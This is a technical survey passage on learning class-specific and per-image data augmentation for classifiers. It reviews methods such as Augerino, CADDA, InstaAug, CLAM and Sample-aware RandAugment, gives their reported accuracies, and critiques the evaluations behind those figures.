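Mahan, Kvinge and Doster (2021), in *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs*, let a network learn how far to transform each class. They started from Augerino, a method that learns one range of transformations for a whole dataset along with the network's weights, and gave each class its own range. If θ_k is the range for class k and there are K classes, the loss on an example is

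E_g [ L(f(g·x), y) ] − (λ/K) Σ_k ‖θ_k‖²,

where the program draws g from the range of class y. The second term rewards wide ranges, and λ sets the size of the reward. Each range therefore widens until the extra classification errors cost more than the reward is worth.

Mahan and colleagues also average predictions over four transformed copies of each image at test time. Because the label is unknown then, their network first classifies the untransformed image, and the program draws the copies from the predicted class's range. If the first prediction is wrong, the copies come from the wrong range.

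The table compares the test accuracy of the two methods, in percent. In the first three experiments, Mahan and colleagues altered the training and test images of each class by different amounts. In the last, they used unaltered photographs from ten classes. They expected five of the classes, such as crabs and sunflowers, to look much the same at any angle, and the other five, such as houses and roads, to look different.

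| Experiment | One range for all classes | One range per class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6s and 9s turned up to 45°, other digits by any angle | 96.90 | 97.49 |
| MNIST, digits turned up to 0°, 30°, 45° or 60° depending on class | 98.55 | 98.18 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness changed in five of ten classes | 77.27 | 73.39 |
| CIFAR-100, ten classes, unaltered | 77.6 | 72.5 |

In the first experiment, the shared range settled at about 119 degrees in either direction, which is too wide for 6s and 9s and too narrow for the other digits. Separate ranges solved this and cut the error rate by about a fifth. When Mahan and colleagues rotated a test 6 past 90 degrees, the class-specific network classified it as a 9, while the shared one often still classified it as a 6.

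Separate ranges did worse than a shared range in the other three comparisons. In the second experiment, the shared range was only about 54 degrees, too narrow to make a 6 look like a 9, so separate ranges had little to fix. In the third, Mahan and colleagues suggest that extra changes of brightness did no harm to the classes that didn't need them. Separate ranges give up this extra variety. With ten classes, the network also has to learn each range from a tenth of the data.

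On the unaltered photographs, the learned ranges were mostly sensible. The network learned little rotation for clocks, many of which were clock towers, and more than expected for the sea, which can look similar upside down. It was more accurate than the shared version on crabs at every angle, but five points less accurate overall. Mahan and colleagues think a more flexible network and longer training could fix this.

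The results include no measure of variation between runs, so the differences of less than a point on MNIST could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the losses of four and five points on photographs. The altered datasets also can't show whether a class-specific transformation does harm by giving away the label, because the test images follow the same pattern. In the first experiment, an upside-down digit is never a 6 or a 9 in training or testing, so a network can use this clue to score better on the test.

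### Sleep stages from brain signals

Class-specific augmentation is most attractive where nobody has good intuitions about which transformations are harmless. Rommel and colleagues studied EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. To diagnose sleep disorders, specialists label each 30-second window as wakefulness, REM sleep, or one of three stages of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3, from lightest to deepest).

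Wakefulness and N1 have characteristic rhythms that run through the signal, while N2 contains brief waves called spindles and K-complexes. Blanking out a short stretch of the signal should therefore be fairly safe for wakefulness and N1, but it could erase the waves that identify N2. Playing the signal backwards preserves its rhythms but reverses K-complexes, which are asymmetric.

To test whether the choice matters, Rommel and colleagues took every pair of augmentations, tried assigning one or the other to each stage, and trained a small network on 350 windows. They repeated this on ten different splits of the data. The assignment that did best on the validation data was

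- channel dropout, which silences randomly chosen electrodes, for wakefulness and N3,
- sign flip, which multiplies the whole signal by −1, for N1, N2 and REM.

Flipping the sign has the same effect as swapping the two electrodes used to measure the voltage. On recordings from eight people held out for testing, this combination did better than using either augmentation for every stage. The combination includes neither blanking nor reversal, so the result supports the general idea that stages need different augmentations, but not the specific predictions about K-complexes and spindles. The training set was also very small, which is when augmentation helps most.

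Trying every assignment is impractical with more operations, so Rommel and colleagues developed CADDA, which adjusts the policy by gradient descent during training. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a trial training step on augmented data.
2. Measure the network's loss on separate validation data after that step.
3. Change the policy in the direction that would have lowered the validation loss.
4. Take the real training step with the new policy.

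Choosing an operation from a list is discrete, so it has no gradient. CADDA replaces the choice with a smooth approximation.

Rommel and colleagues tested CADDA on a second sleep dataset, with 24 nights for training, 24 for validation and 12 for testing. CADDA searched five times faster than AutoAugment, an earlier method that trains many networks to score candidate policies, and was more accurate than Fast AutoAugment, a quicker variant. But it was no more accurate than the same gradient method with one policy for all sleep stages. With a separate policy for each of the five stages, the exponent in their formula for the size of the search space rises from 10 to 50. They suggest that this space is still too large, or that their small network cannot represent such complicated invariances.

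The hand-picked class-specific policy beat its uniform counterparts, but the automatically learned one didn't. The first comparison tested only two operations at a time and used very little data, while the second is closer to how someone would use the method.

### Diseased leaves and rare migraines

Saleem, Balu and colleagues (2024) later applied the idea to another specialised dataset in *Class-specific Data Augmentation for Plant Stress Classification*. They classified photographs of soybean leaves as healthy or as showing one of eight diseases and other stresses. Potassium deficiency first shows as yellowing at the tip of the leaf, so an augmentation that covers the tip can remove the evidence for the label.

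Saleem and colleagues searched for the probability of applying each of 15 transformations to each of nine classes. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11¹³⁵ ≈ 10¹⁴⁰ possible tables, compared with 11¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ if all classes share the same probabilities. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates, mixes their probabilities and adds random changes. To save compute, they scored each candidate by retraining only the last layer of an existing network for five passes through the data.

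Average accuracy across classes rose from 95.09% to 97.61%. Accuracy rose from 83.01% to 88.89% on bacterial blight and from 85.71% to 94.05% on bacterial pustule, the two hardest classes, which even experts confuse. The baseline network was trained without augmentation, so a good uniform policy might have achieved much of the same improvement. Saleem and colleagues also scored the candidates on the test set during the search, so the winning policy was chosen partly because it suited those 1,662 images, and its accuracy on new leaves is probably lower.

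*Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) avoids a large search by using a much simpler rule. It creates synthetic patients instead of transforming real ones, and a single threshold on the number of examples in a class decides which type of generator that class gets. The rule is based on preliminary experiments in which generative models did better on classes of moderate size, while simpler probabilistic models were more stable on very small ones.

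### Switching off the crops on ImageNet

The largest test of class-specific augmentation is on ImageNet. Balestriero and colleagues first estimated how much there was to gain. ResNet-50 averages 77.14% accuracy with the standard minimum crop of 8%, and 77.29% with a minimum of 10%, the best single setting they tried. The average is 79.37% if each class is scored by whichever of their networks did best on it.

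No trained network achieved that last figure, and it may be out of reach, because choosing the right network for each test picture would require already knowing the picture's class. Picking the best network for each class can also make the average misleadingly high. With 1,000 classifiers, one per class, that each label every picture with their own class, each classifier is right 0.1% of the time, but picking the best one for each class gives an average of 100%. The networks in the experiment are far more alike than that, but part of the 2.2-point gain may still come from the same effect, since a network can do well on "sunglasses" by also calling every "sunglass" picture "sunglasses".

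Balestriero and colleagues then trained single networks with random crops only for the classes that benefit from them, which left out between 1% and 5% of the classes. As they strengthened the crops, accuracy on the excluded classes fell about as fast as it had when every class got random crops.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this experiment as a baseline and got a worse result. The 50 most harmed classes averaged 43.02% accuracy, against 53.93% with standard crops for every class, so exempting the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by a further 11 points.

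### Weakening the crops of the rival class

Because Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap between classes, they changed the crops of the class that wrongly absorbs pictures from the damaged one. When a network labels more and more tobacco shops "barbershop" as the crops get stronger, one should crop the barbershops less. They turned this into a procedure:

1. Train networks at ten crop strengths.
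2. For each class, count the false positives (pictures from other classes that the network assigns to it) and the false negatives (its own pictures that the network assigns elsewhere).
3. Select the m classes whose false positives rise most under the strongest crops.
4. For each of these, choose the crop strength at which false positives and false negatives add up to the fewest.
5. Train a new network from scratch with these settings, and keep the standard 8% minimum for all the other classes.

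Counting both false positives and false negatives keeps the procedure from weakening crops too much, because crops also give the model useful variety for most classes. Suppose a class has 20 false positives and 12 false negatives with a minimum crop of 8%, 9 and 15 with a minimum of 50%, and 7 and 22 with almost no cropping. The totals are 32, 24 and 29, so the procedure picks 50%, even though almost no cropping gives the fewest false positives.

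The table gives accuracy in percent on the original ImageNet labels.

| Augmentation | All 1,000 classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum crop of 8% for every class | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| Minimum crop of 60% for every class | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| No random crops for the damaged classes | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Weaker crops for 10 absorbing classes | 76.70 | 54.99 | 77.84 |
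| Weaker crops for 30 absorbing classes | 76.70 | 55.48 | 77.82 |
| Weaker crops for 50 absorbing classes | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

Changing the augmentation for 50 classes raised the worst-hit group by 2.4 points and lowered the overall average by 0.1. Using mild crops for every class would have raised the same group by 5.2 points, so the procedure achieved a little under half of that gain while lowering the average by a twentieth as much.

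The 50 classes have 2,500 validation images, and the new network gets about 60 more of them right. The other classes have 47,500, and it gets about 114 more of those wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one cares about the worst-hit classes.

The reported gain is also probably somewhat too high, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the classes and the crop strengths by counting mistakes on the validation set, then measured accuracy on the same images. The differences are much larger than the variation between training runs, but the gain could still be smaller on new images.

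The gain is smaller but doesn't disappear when accuracy is measured with ReaL, a corrected set of labels that allows several answers per picture. Accuracy on the 50 classes that lose most under ReaL rose from 70.66% to between 72.01% and 72.28%, so the procedure does more than change which of two acceptable answers the network prefers. It also worked on a small vision transformer, where weakening the crops of just ten classes raised accuracy on the damaged classes from 52.28% to 55.49%.

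The timing of the class-specific settings matters too. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network already trained with strong crops and trained it for five more passes with these settings. Accuracy on the damaged classes fell slightly, from 53.93% to 53.4%, and continuing with standard crops had the same effect. They suspect that the network had already memorised its training pictures, so more training on them couldn't repair it.

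### Spill-over or overlap?

Balestriero and colleagues attribute their experiment's failure to the effect that cropping images of other classes has on the exempt ones. They regard cropping as a general constraint on the network, much like weight decay. Applying weight decay only during updates for some classes would, on average, be like using a slightly smaller coefficient for all of them. Similarly, exempting a few percent of the classes from cropping barely changes the constraint, so cropping still harms the exempt classes.

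That is probably not the full explanation, because changing the crops of just ten well-chosen classes, 1% of the total, raised accuracy on the damaged group by 1.1 points in ResNet-50 and by 3.2 in the vision transformer. If only the number of changed classes mattered, changing so few should have almost no effect. This is strong evidence for overlap, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not report a control that weakened the crops of 50 randomly chosen classes, which would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right ones.

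Spill-over also can't easily explain why the exempt classes did 11 points worse than under uniform cropping, since it predicts that they should do about the same, but overlap can. In the earlier example, 15% of car crops and 10% of wheel crops show a wheel with some bodywork, so the network already tends to answer "car" for this view. If the program stops cropping the wheels and only 5% of wheel pictures now show it, "car" is the label on 15 of every 20 such views, which pushes the network further toward the wrong answer for wheels.

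Overlap doesn't explain everything either, because weight decay and dropout also hurt some classes more than others without producing misleading crops. More than half of the recoverable loss also remained after the procedure based on overlap. Some of that may come from a general constraint of the kind Balestriero and colleagues describe, or from an imperfect choice of classes and crop strengths.

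Zhou and colleagues found that networks learn invariances mostly class by class, which seems to count against spill-over. If little invariance passes between classes, the invariance to cropping that the network learns on the other classes should not carry over to the exempt ones. The exempt classes should instead miss the benefits of cropping, which is another possible reason for the 43.02%. The finding doesn't count against overlap, which needs no transfer of invariance.

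But the studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured how much predictions change when the input is transformed, on small datasets with classes of very unequal size. The ImageNet studies measured accuracy on ordinary pictures, and neither reported how sensitive the network was to cropping on the exempt classes. If the network were as insensitive to cropping on those classes as on the others, that would support spill-over.

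The ImageNet result also gives indirect evidence about giveaways. Because the exempt classes never got random crops, a training picture that showed the whole scene was more likely to come from one of them. Test pictures also show nearly the whole scene, so a network that relied on this clue would have predicted the exempt classes too often, which would have raised their accuracy. Their accuracy fell, so any such effect was weaker than whatever was lowering it.

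### Changing the weights instead of the transformations

Another approach is to keep the augmentation uniform and give more weight in training to the classes with low accuracy. Jiang and colleagues do this with CLAM (class-dependent multiplicative weights), which they formulate as a two-player game. One player trains the network to maximise a weighted average of the class accuracies. The other chooses the weights to minimise that average, which puts more weight on the least accurate classes.

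After each pass through the data, CLAM multiplies the weight w_i of class i by e^(−τ·v_i), where v_i is the accuracy on that class and τ controls the speed of change. It then rescales the weights to add up to one. With two classes at accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, equal starting weights and τ = 1, the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60. The next pass counts errors on the weaker class one and a half times as much as errors on the stronger one.

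Without a limit, all the weight would move to the worst class, then to whichever class became the worst as a result. Jiang and colleagues observed this oscillation in their experiments, so CLAM sets a minimum weight for every class. They prove that the weight-choosing player's average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights as training continues, but the proof covers an idealised version of the game, not the gradient descent they use in practice.

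Weighting errors by class can counteract overlap without changing any crops. In the example where 15 of 25 ambiguous crops have the label "car", counting errors on wheels 1.6 times as much makes the 10 wheel crops count as 16, so the best answer for the group becomes "wheel". The model then gets the 15 car crops wrong instead.

The table compares CLAM with ordinary training of ResNet-50. Each figure is an accuracy in percent, averaged over eight crop settings.

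| Dataset | Worst tenth of classes, ordinary | Worst tenth, CLAM | All classes, ordinary | All classes, CLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 85.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 81.0 | 82.5 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 53.8 | 54.8 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| ImageNet | 35.9 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 69.6 |

On the four smaller datasets, CLAM raised accuracy on the worst classes by 1 to 3 points with almost no drop in average accuracy. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on the worst tenth of classes by 0.8 points but lowered the average over all classes by 0.7. An older scheme, which gives the largest of a fixed set of weights to whichever class is doing worst, did almost as well on ImageNet, with 36.6% on the worst classes and 70.0% on average. But it lowered accuracy on the worst classes of Mini-ImageNet to 47.7%, so CLAM was more reliable.

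These figures can't be compared directly with the 2.4-point gain from weaker crops, because the classes with the lowest accuracy are mostly not the ones that cropping harms. A class whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% under strong crops would get little extra weight from CLAM, but Kirichenko and colleagues' procedure could help it by changing the crops of the class its pictures are mistaken for.

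## Can the right transformations be learned for each example?

Giving each class its own augmentation still applies the same distribution of transformations to every image in the class. If a cow fills the frame, a crop that removes half the image still shows a cow, but the same crop of a small cow in a large meadow may show only grass. Instance-specific augmentation chooses a separate distribution of transformations Q_x for each input x. Unlike a class-specific distribution, Q_x doesn't depend on the label, so a program can also use it on test images.

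Researchers began with the simpler problem of learning one distribution of transformations for a whole dataset. The main difficulty, which later methods for individual examples share, is that the training loss is usually lowest when no transformation is applied.

### Searching with held-out images

AutoAugment avoids this difficulty because it doesn't use the training loss to choose a policy. It trains a network with a candidate policy, measures accuracy on held-out images, and uses the score to propose better candidates. Each candidate consists of pairs of operations with fixed strengths and probabilities. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (Xiao, Yu and Yu, 2025) reports that early searches of this kind took hundreds or thousands of GPU hours, even with a smaller network or a subset of the data.

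RandAugment reduces the search to two numbers, N and M. For each training image, it draws N operations at random from a list of 14, such as rotation, shearing and changes of contrast, and applies them all at the same strength M. Trying four values each of N and M takes only 16 training runs. TrivialAugment removes the search by applying one random operation at a random strength to each image.

The simpler methods were at least as accurate as AutoAugment on CIFAR-100. With the same type of network, published accuracies are 82.9% for AutoAugment, 83.3% for RandAugment and 84.3% for TrivialAugment, which used a wider range of augmentation strengths.

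### Augerino and the reward for wide ranges

Augerino, the starting point for the class-specific ranges of Mahan and colleagues, learns a single range by gradient descent on the training data. In *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020) write a random rotation angle as θε, where θ is the largest angle allowed and ε is a random number between −1 and 1. The rotated image changes smoothly with θ, so the program can compute how the loss changes with θ and adjust θ like any other parameter. At test time, Augerino averages the network's predictions over several randomly transformed copies of the input.

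The training loss alone gives no reason to increase θ. A wider range adds copies that the network has to fit with the same weights. If it can fit them all, the loss stays the same; otherwise, it usually rises.

In the earlier linear example with two noisy labels, least squares without augmentation fitted the noise exactly, with zero training loss. Flipping the sign of x₂ half the time gave the true rule, but with a training loss of 0.16. A method that chose the flip probability to minimize training loss would therefore set it to zero.

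Augerino therefore subtracts λ‖θ‖² from the loss, which rewards wide ranges in the same way as the class-specific version. Benton and colleagues argue that a small reward is enough, because the loss is flat inside the range of harmless transformations and rises steeply outside it.

One test of Augerino used pictures of two video game characters, Mario and Iggy. Each picture was rotated at most 45 degrees from upright or from upside down, and the four classes were the combinations of character and orientation. An extra rotation of up to 45 degrees never turns a picture past the horizontal, so the label stays correct. If the original angles are evenly spread, extra rotations of up to 60 degrees mislabel about 2% of the copies, and rotations of up to 90 degrees mislabel 12.5%. Augerino learned a range close to 45 degrees with each of three reward sizes, the largest ten times the smallest. On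 photographs of faces where the label was the angle of rotation, it learned not to rotate.

The reward is less robust than these results suggest. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) found that on partly rotated MNIST digits the learned range depended on λ and on how the range was parameterised. If the program stores 1/θ instead of θ, rewarding large parameters favours narrow ranges. The paper proposes a Bayesian objective that scores a range by how well the model fits on average over many plausible weights, instead of with the best weights. That average penalises unnecessary flexibility, so the method needs no separate reward.

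### Small tilts but no half turns

Chatzipantazis, Pertigkiozolou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization*, also learn a distribution for the whole dataset together with the network. They confirm that without a penalty the learned distribution typically collapses to doing nothing. Their method learns a probability π and a maximum size α for each type of transformation, and they derive the penalty from a bound on the error on new data. For a transformation with an adjustable size, the penalty is

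KL(π ‖ 0.99) + π·log(A/α),

where A is the largest size allowed and the first term compares two yes-or-no choices with these probabilities. Never applying the transformation costs 4.6, always applying it over half the allowed range costs 0.70, and always applying it over the full range costs 0.01. The total is multiplied by an adjustable weight and added to the training loss.

On MNIST, the method learned to rotate digits by up to 0.31 radians, or about 18 degrees, in either direction. The probabilities of half turns and left-right flips fell to zero. On a version of MNIST with randomly rotated digits, it learned to use all rotations, and the network classified 99.1% of test digits correctly, compared with 98.9% for Augerino.

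On photographs, the method worked well but no better than random choice. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.1% without augmentation, 79.4% with Augerino plus flips, 82.7% with this method and 83.1% with TrivialAugment, which chooses transformations at random.

Chatzipantazis and colleagues also prove that minimising the loss over both networks and transformations does no worse than ordinary training, if the search includes a distribution of transformations that leave the data distribution unchanged. Upright digits don't satisfy this condition for rotations, because tilted digits are less common. The theorem doesn't single out the widest valid distribution, since applying no transformation also satisfies the condition. The preference for wider ranges comes from the penalty.

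### Leaves and lemons

A range of 18 degrees is a compromise, because a 0 could turn by any angle but a 6 could not. Miao, Rainforth and colleagues give a similar example with colour in their paper on InstaAug, which learns a distribution of transformations for each image. A yellow leaf that turns green is still a leaf, but a lemon that turns green looks like a lime. Any single distribution for both images gives either the leaf too little variety or the lemon too much.

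Miao, Rainforth and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances*, point out that a single distribution over transformations could in theory work for every image if the transformations adapted to the image, as in "turn green unless this is a lemon". Ordinary rotations, crops and colour changes don't adapt to what the image shows, so the distribution has to depend on the image instead.

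For the Mario and Iggy pictures, a shared range of rotations leaves out many that are safe for an individual picture. A picture tilted 30 degrees clockwise can turn another 60 degrees clockwise or 120 degrees anticlockwise before it crosses the horizontal. That is a range of 180 degrees, while the widest symmetric range that is safe for every picture covers only 90.

### How InstaAug works

InstaAug adds a second neural network, called the invariance module, in front of the classifier. Each training step goes as follows.

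1. The module takes an image and outputs the parameters of a distribution. For rotation, these are a minimum and a maximum angle.
2. The program draws a transformation from that distribution and applies it to the image.
3. The classifier predicts a label for the transformed image, and the program compares this with the original label.
4. Gradient descent updates the classifier and the module together.

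The two networks minimise

E [ L(f(g·x), y) − λ·H(Q_x) ],

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For an even spread over a range of width w, the entropy is log w, so doubling the range always adds 0.69. The entropy term plays the same role as Augerino's reward.

Suppose a colour range of width w degrees adds 0.001w to the loss on the leaf and 0.01w to the loss on the lemon, and λ = 0.1. For the leaf, the module minimises 0.001w − 0.1·log w and chooses a range of 100 degrees. For the lemon, it minimises 0.01w − 0.1·log w and chooses 10 degrees. A single range for both would be about 18 degrees.

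InstaAug adjusts λ during training because no fixed value worked well throughout. At the start, the classifier is weak and its loss hardly depends on the transformation, so a large λ pushes the ranges to their maximum and mixes up the classes. A small λ lets the ranges shrink to nothing within a few epochs. Miao and colleagues therefore set bounds on the average entropy. InstaAug raises λ when the average falls below the lower bound and reduces it when the average exceeds the upper bound.

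The bounds apply to the average over images, so the programmer sets the overall amount of variety and the module divides it among the images. In tests with crops on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, bounds of 3 and 3.5 gave 66.0% accuracy, while bounds of 0 and 0.5 gave 52.1%, worse than no augmentation. An entropy of 3 to 3.5 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 20 to 33 crops.

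Crops need a different kind of distribution from rotations. An image may have important content in several places, and the best crop size depends on the position, so independent ranges for size and position don't fit well. A module that output such ranges got stuck on crops that barely varied. Miao and colleagues instead trained the module to assign a probability to each crop in a large fixed set. The module is a convolutional network in which each unit responds to one patch of the image, and the unit's activation sets the probability of cropping to that patch. Units in early layers correspond to small patches and units in later layers to large ones. Choosing from a list can't be differentiated, so training uses a standard trial-and-error estimate of the gradient, which makes crops with a low loss more likely.

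### What InstaAug gains

On Mario and Iggy, InstaAug's ranges extended almost to the class boundary for each picture, while Augerino found only part of each range.

The table shows the percentage of Tiny ImageNet test images classified correctly. Every method that used augmentation also averaged its predictions over 50 transformed copies of each test image.

| Method | Distribution depends on the image | Accuracy |
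|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | – | 55.06 |
| Augerino | no | 55.02 |
| InstaAug with one distribution for all images | no | 63.20 |
| Random crops with a tuned range of sizes | no | 64.49 |
| InstaAug with ranges instead of a list of crops | yes | 55.39 |
| AdaAug | yes | 64.03 |
| InstaAug | yes | 66.02 |

InstaAug was 2.8 points better than its shared version, but only 1.5 points better than tuned random crops. The second comparison is fairer, because the shared version had failed to find the best crop sizes. A class-specific version reached 60.55%. Choosing a good distribution of crops mattered even more than adapting it to the image, since the version with ranges barely improved on no augmentation. InstaAug took about 10 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 7 for random crops.

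CutMix scored 65.09% in its own paper. That figure isn't directly comparable, because Miao and colleagues didn't run CutMix themselves.

They also tested colour changes on RawFooT, which contains photographs of 68 raw foods under 46 kinds of lighting. The networks trained on photographs taken under one kind of daylight and were tested on all 46 kinds of lighting. Accuracy was 72.9% without augmentation, 79.0% with Augerino, 80.0% with random colour changes whose strength was chosen by a search over 216 settings, and 81.1% with InstaAug. With eight kinds of lighting in the training data, random changes no longer helped (87.3%, against 87.8% without augmentation), but InstaAug still did (89.6%).

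On RawFooT, the module tended to brighten dark images and darken bright ones. This part of what it learned is not an invariance in the usual sense, because it brings the images closer together in brightness, much as canonicalization brings inputs to a standard pose.

The module can also improve a pretrained classifier. Miao and colleagues kept a ResNet-50 fixed, trained the module on ImageNet, and averaged the classifier's predictions over ten crops per test image. They then used the same module with two other networks without further training.

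| Test-time method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | XCiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uncropped view | 80.43 | 69.73 | 86.34 |
| Ten random crops | 79.60 | 67.87 | 82.84 |
| Ten copies from AutoAugment | 79.20 | 63.96 | 82.43 |
| Ten crops from InstaAug | 81.18 | 70.96 | 86.47 |

The gains range from 0.1 to 1.2 points, and each prediction takes about ten times as much computation. The other methods made every network less accurate, so choosing crops for each image mattered here.

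### AdaAug and MetaAugment

Two other methods adapt augmentation to each image but, like AutoAugment, learn from held-out images. *AdaAug* (Cheung and Yeung, 2022) uses the classifier's internal features of an image to choose among a fixed list of operations. A single linear layer converts the features into a probability and a strength for each operation, and is trained to reduce the loss on the held-out images. Cheung and Yeung report that the learned policies also transfer well to new datasets of flowers, pets, aircraft and cars.

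*MetaAugment* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2020) weights the loss of each transformed image, without changing how the program draws transformations for each image. A small policy network takes a transformation and the resulting image, and outputs the weight. A green lemon could get a weight of 0.1 and a green leaf a weight of 1, so the mislabelled lemon would have little effect on training. The classifier minimises the weighted loss on the training images, while the policy network minimises the classifier's loss on held-out images.

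Miao and colleagues argue that neither method can represent a detailed invariance. Both can decide whether to crop and how strongly, but not which part of the picture to keep. AdaAug's linear layer also limits how finely it can distinguish images. Miao and colleagues add that MetaAugment in practice averages its weights over the training images and applies the resulting policy to all of them, so its transformations are not really specific to each image.

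AdaAug has no clear advantage in accuracy. It matched AutoAugment on CIFAR-10 (97.4%) and CIFAR-100 (82.9%). It did slightly worse than tuned random crops on Tiny ImageNet, and its 75.3% on RawFooT was almost five points below random colour changes. The Tiny ImageNet and RawFooT results come from Miao and colleagues, who were testing a competing method.

### Setting only the strength

Most recent methods choose the operation at random and adapt only its strength. They usually apply strong transformations to images that are easy for the network and mild ones to images that are hard for it.

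Sample-aware RandAugment splits each batch in two. The program augments the first half with random operations at random strengths and updates the network. The updated network then classifies the unaltered images in the second half, and the program augments each of these images with a strength of

(p_y / ‖p‖)^γ,

where p is the list of predicted class probabilities, ‖p‖ is its length as a vector, p_y is the probability of the correct class, and γ is an adjustable power. With two classes and γ = 1, an image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.9 has a strength of 0.99, and one whose correct class gets 0.1 has a strength of 0.11. The largest rotation is 30 degrees, so the program would rotate the easy image by almost 30 degrees and the hard one by about 3.

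Yang, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation via Gradient-Guided and Sample-Aware Influence Estimation*, measure stability instead. Their method, SADA, records how much the network's prediction for each image changes between training steps and how much those changes vary over about five epochs. Images with steady changes get strong augmentation, and those with erratic changes get mild augmentation. *AdaAugment* (2024) sets the strength with a second network, whose reward compares the loss on adaptively augmented images with the losses on unaltered and fully augmented ones.

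The table compares published accuracies, in percent, for a WideResNet on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The SADA figures come from Yang and colleagues. The rest come from a comparison by Xiao and colleagues, who took most of them from the original papers, so the training set-ups differ somewhat.

| Method | What it adapts to | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | the dataset | 97.4 | 82.9 | 77.6 |
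| RandAugment | the dataset | 97.3 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| TrivialAugment | nothing | 97.46 | 84.33 | 78.07 |
| AdaAug | each image | 97.4 | 82.9 | – |
| AdaAugment | each image | 97.66 | 83.23 | 78.2 |
| SADA | each image | 97.66 | 83.17 | 78.4 |
| Sample-aware RandAugment | each image | 97.67 | 84.64 | 78.31 |

The per-image methods are at most 0.3 points ahead of TrivialAugment on any dataset, and three of them are behind it on CIFAR-100. Differences between set-ups can be larger than this lead. TrivialAugment scored 84.33% on CIFAR-100 in its original paper but 82.75% in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

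In Yang and colleagues' table, SADA scores 97.66% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.52% for training without these augmentations and 97.50% for the next-best method. They describe the 2.14-point gain over training without these augmentations as a gain over the best competing method. On ImageNet, an earlier method with an auxiliary policy network did slightly better than SADA, at 78.5%, but SADA trained more than twice as fast.

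Xiao and colleagues found larger gains on less familiar datasets. On Food101, a set of food photographs, their method scored 87.0%, compared with 86.0% for RandAugment with settings tuned on ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, their method scored 46.8% and RandAugment scored 45.2%.

CIFAR-10 may be a poor test of any of these methods. *Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard training recipe also blanks out a large square in every image, which already prevents most overfitting and so hides differences between augmentation methods. With this recipe, the paper's method, which adjusts augmentation strengths for the whole dataset, scored 97.53% and TrivialAugment scored 97.60%. Without the blanked squares, and with longer training and a few other changes, the paper's method scored 98.20% and TrivialAugment scored 97.89%.

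### Invariance or difficulty?

Choosing the strength from an example's difficulty takes little account of which transformations preserve its label. Suppose a network is 99% sure that a picture shows a lemon, largely because the fruit is yellow. Sample-aware RandAugment then applies nearly the strongest transformations available, and if the random operation is a colour change, the label may become wrong. The method also uses a single strength for every operation, although a lemon can be rotated by any angle and still be a lemon. InstaAug can learn a wide range of rotations and a narrow range of colour changes for the same picture.

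Difficulty and stability can also lead to opposite choices of augmentation strength. SADA calculates stability from the network's predictions without using the label. If a network makes the same mistake on an image in every epoch, SADA counts the image as stable and gives it strong augmentation, while Sample-aware RandAugment would give it mild augmentation.

One of Xiao and colleagues' experiments suggests that adapting to difficulty adds little on CIFAR-100. With γ set to zero, every image in the second half of the batch gets the maximum strength, whatever its difficulty. This setting reached 84.44% accuracy, compared with 84.64% for the best setting. Most of the improvement over RandAugment's 83.3% must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as training on a mixture of random and very strong transformations.

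These methods may still be useful as regularisation. The network learns little from an easy image after the first few epochs, and a distorted version gives it something new to fit. But neither Xiao and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues test whether the strengths match the transformations each image can tolerate, which the Mario and Iggy experiment does test.

Some newer methods consider both how difficult an image is for the classifier and what the image contains. Xiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets*, use a segmentation model to separate the object from its background. They rotate, resize or partly cover the object, with milder changes when the image's loss is high or falling slowly, and use an image generator to create a new background. On six small sets of photographs, their method averaged 81.8% accuracy,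 against 77.3% for the best earlier generative method and 62.8% for the best method without a generator. Much of the advantage over ordinary transformations probably comes from the generator, which was trained on far more images than these datasets contain. But separating the object from the background also relies on an assumption about which changes preserve the label, and that assumption doesn't come from the classifier being trained.

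### The classifier as its own test

Augerino and InstaAug test whether a transformation preserves the label by the loss of a classifier that is still being trained on the transformed images with their original labels. Neither method separately checks whether those labels are still correct.

Miao and colleagues defend this by splitting the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data into three parts. The first measures how far the transformations change the true label, the second measures how poorly the transformed images cover the range of real inputs, and the third comes from noise in the original labels. The first part is usually positive, so lowering the training loss tends to reduce it, while the entropy term addresses coverage. They acknowledge that the first part isn't guaranteed to be positive.

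The argument works best when a wrong transformation conflicts with other labels in the data. If the dataset contains limes, a lemon recoloured green but still labelled "lemon" resembles pictures labelled "lime", so the classifier's loss rises and the module learns to avoid the change. If there are no limes, nothing in the data contradicts the label and the loss can stay low, which is harmless as long as no limes appear later.

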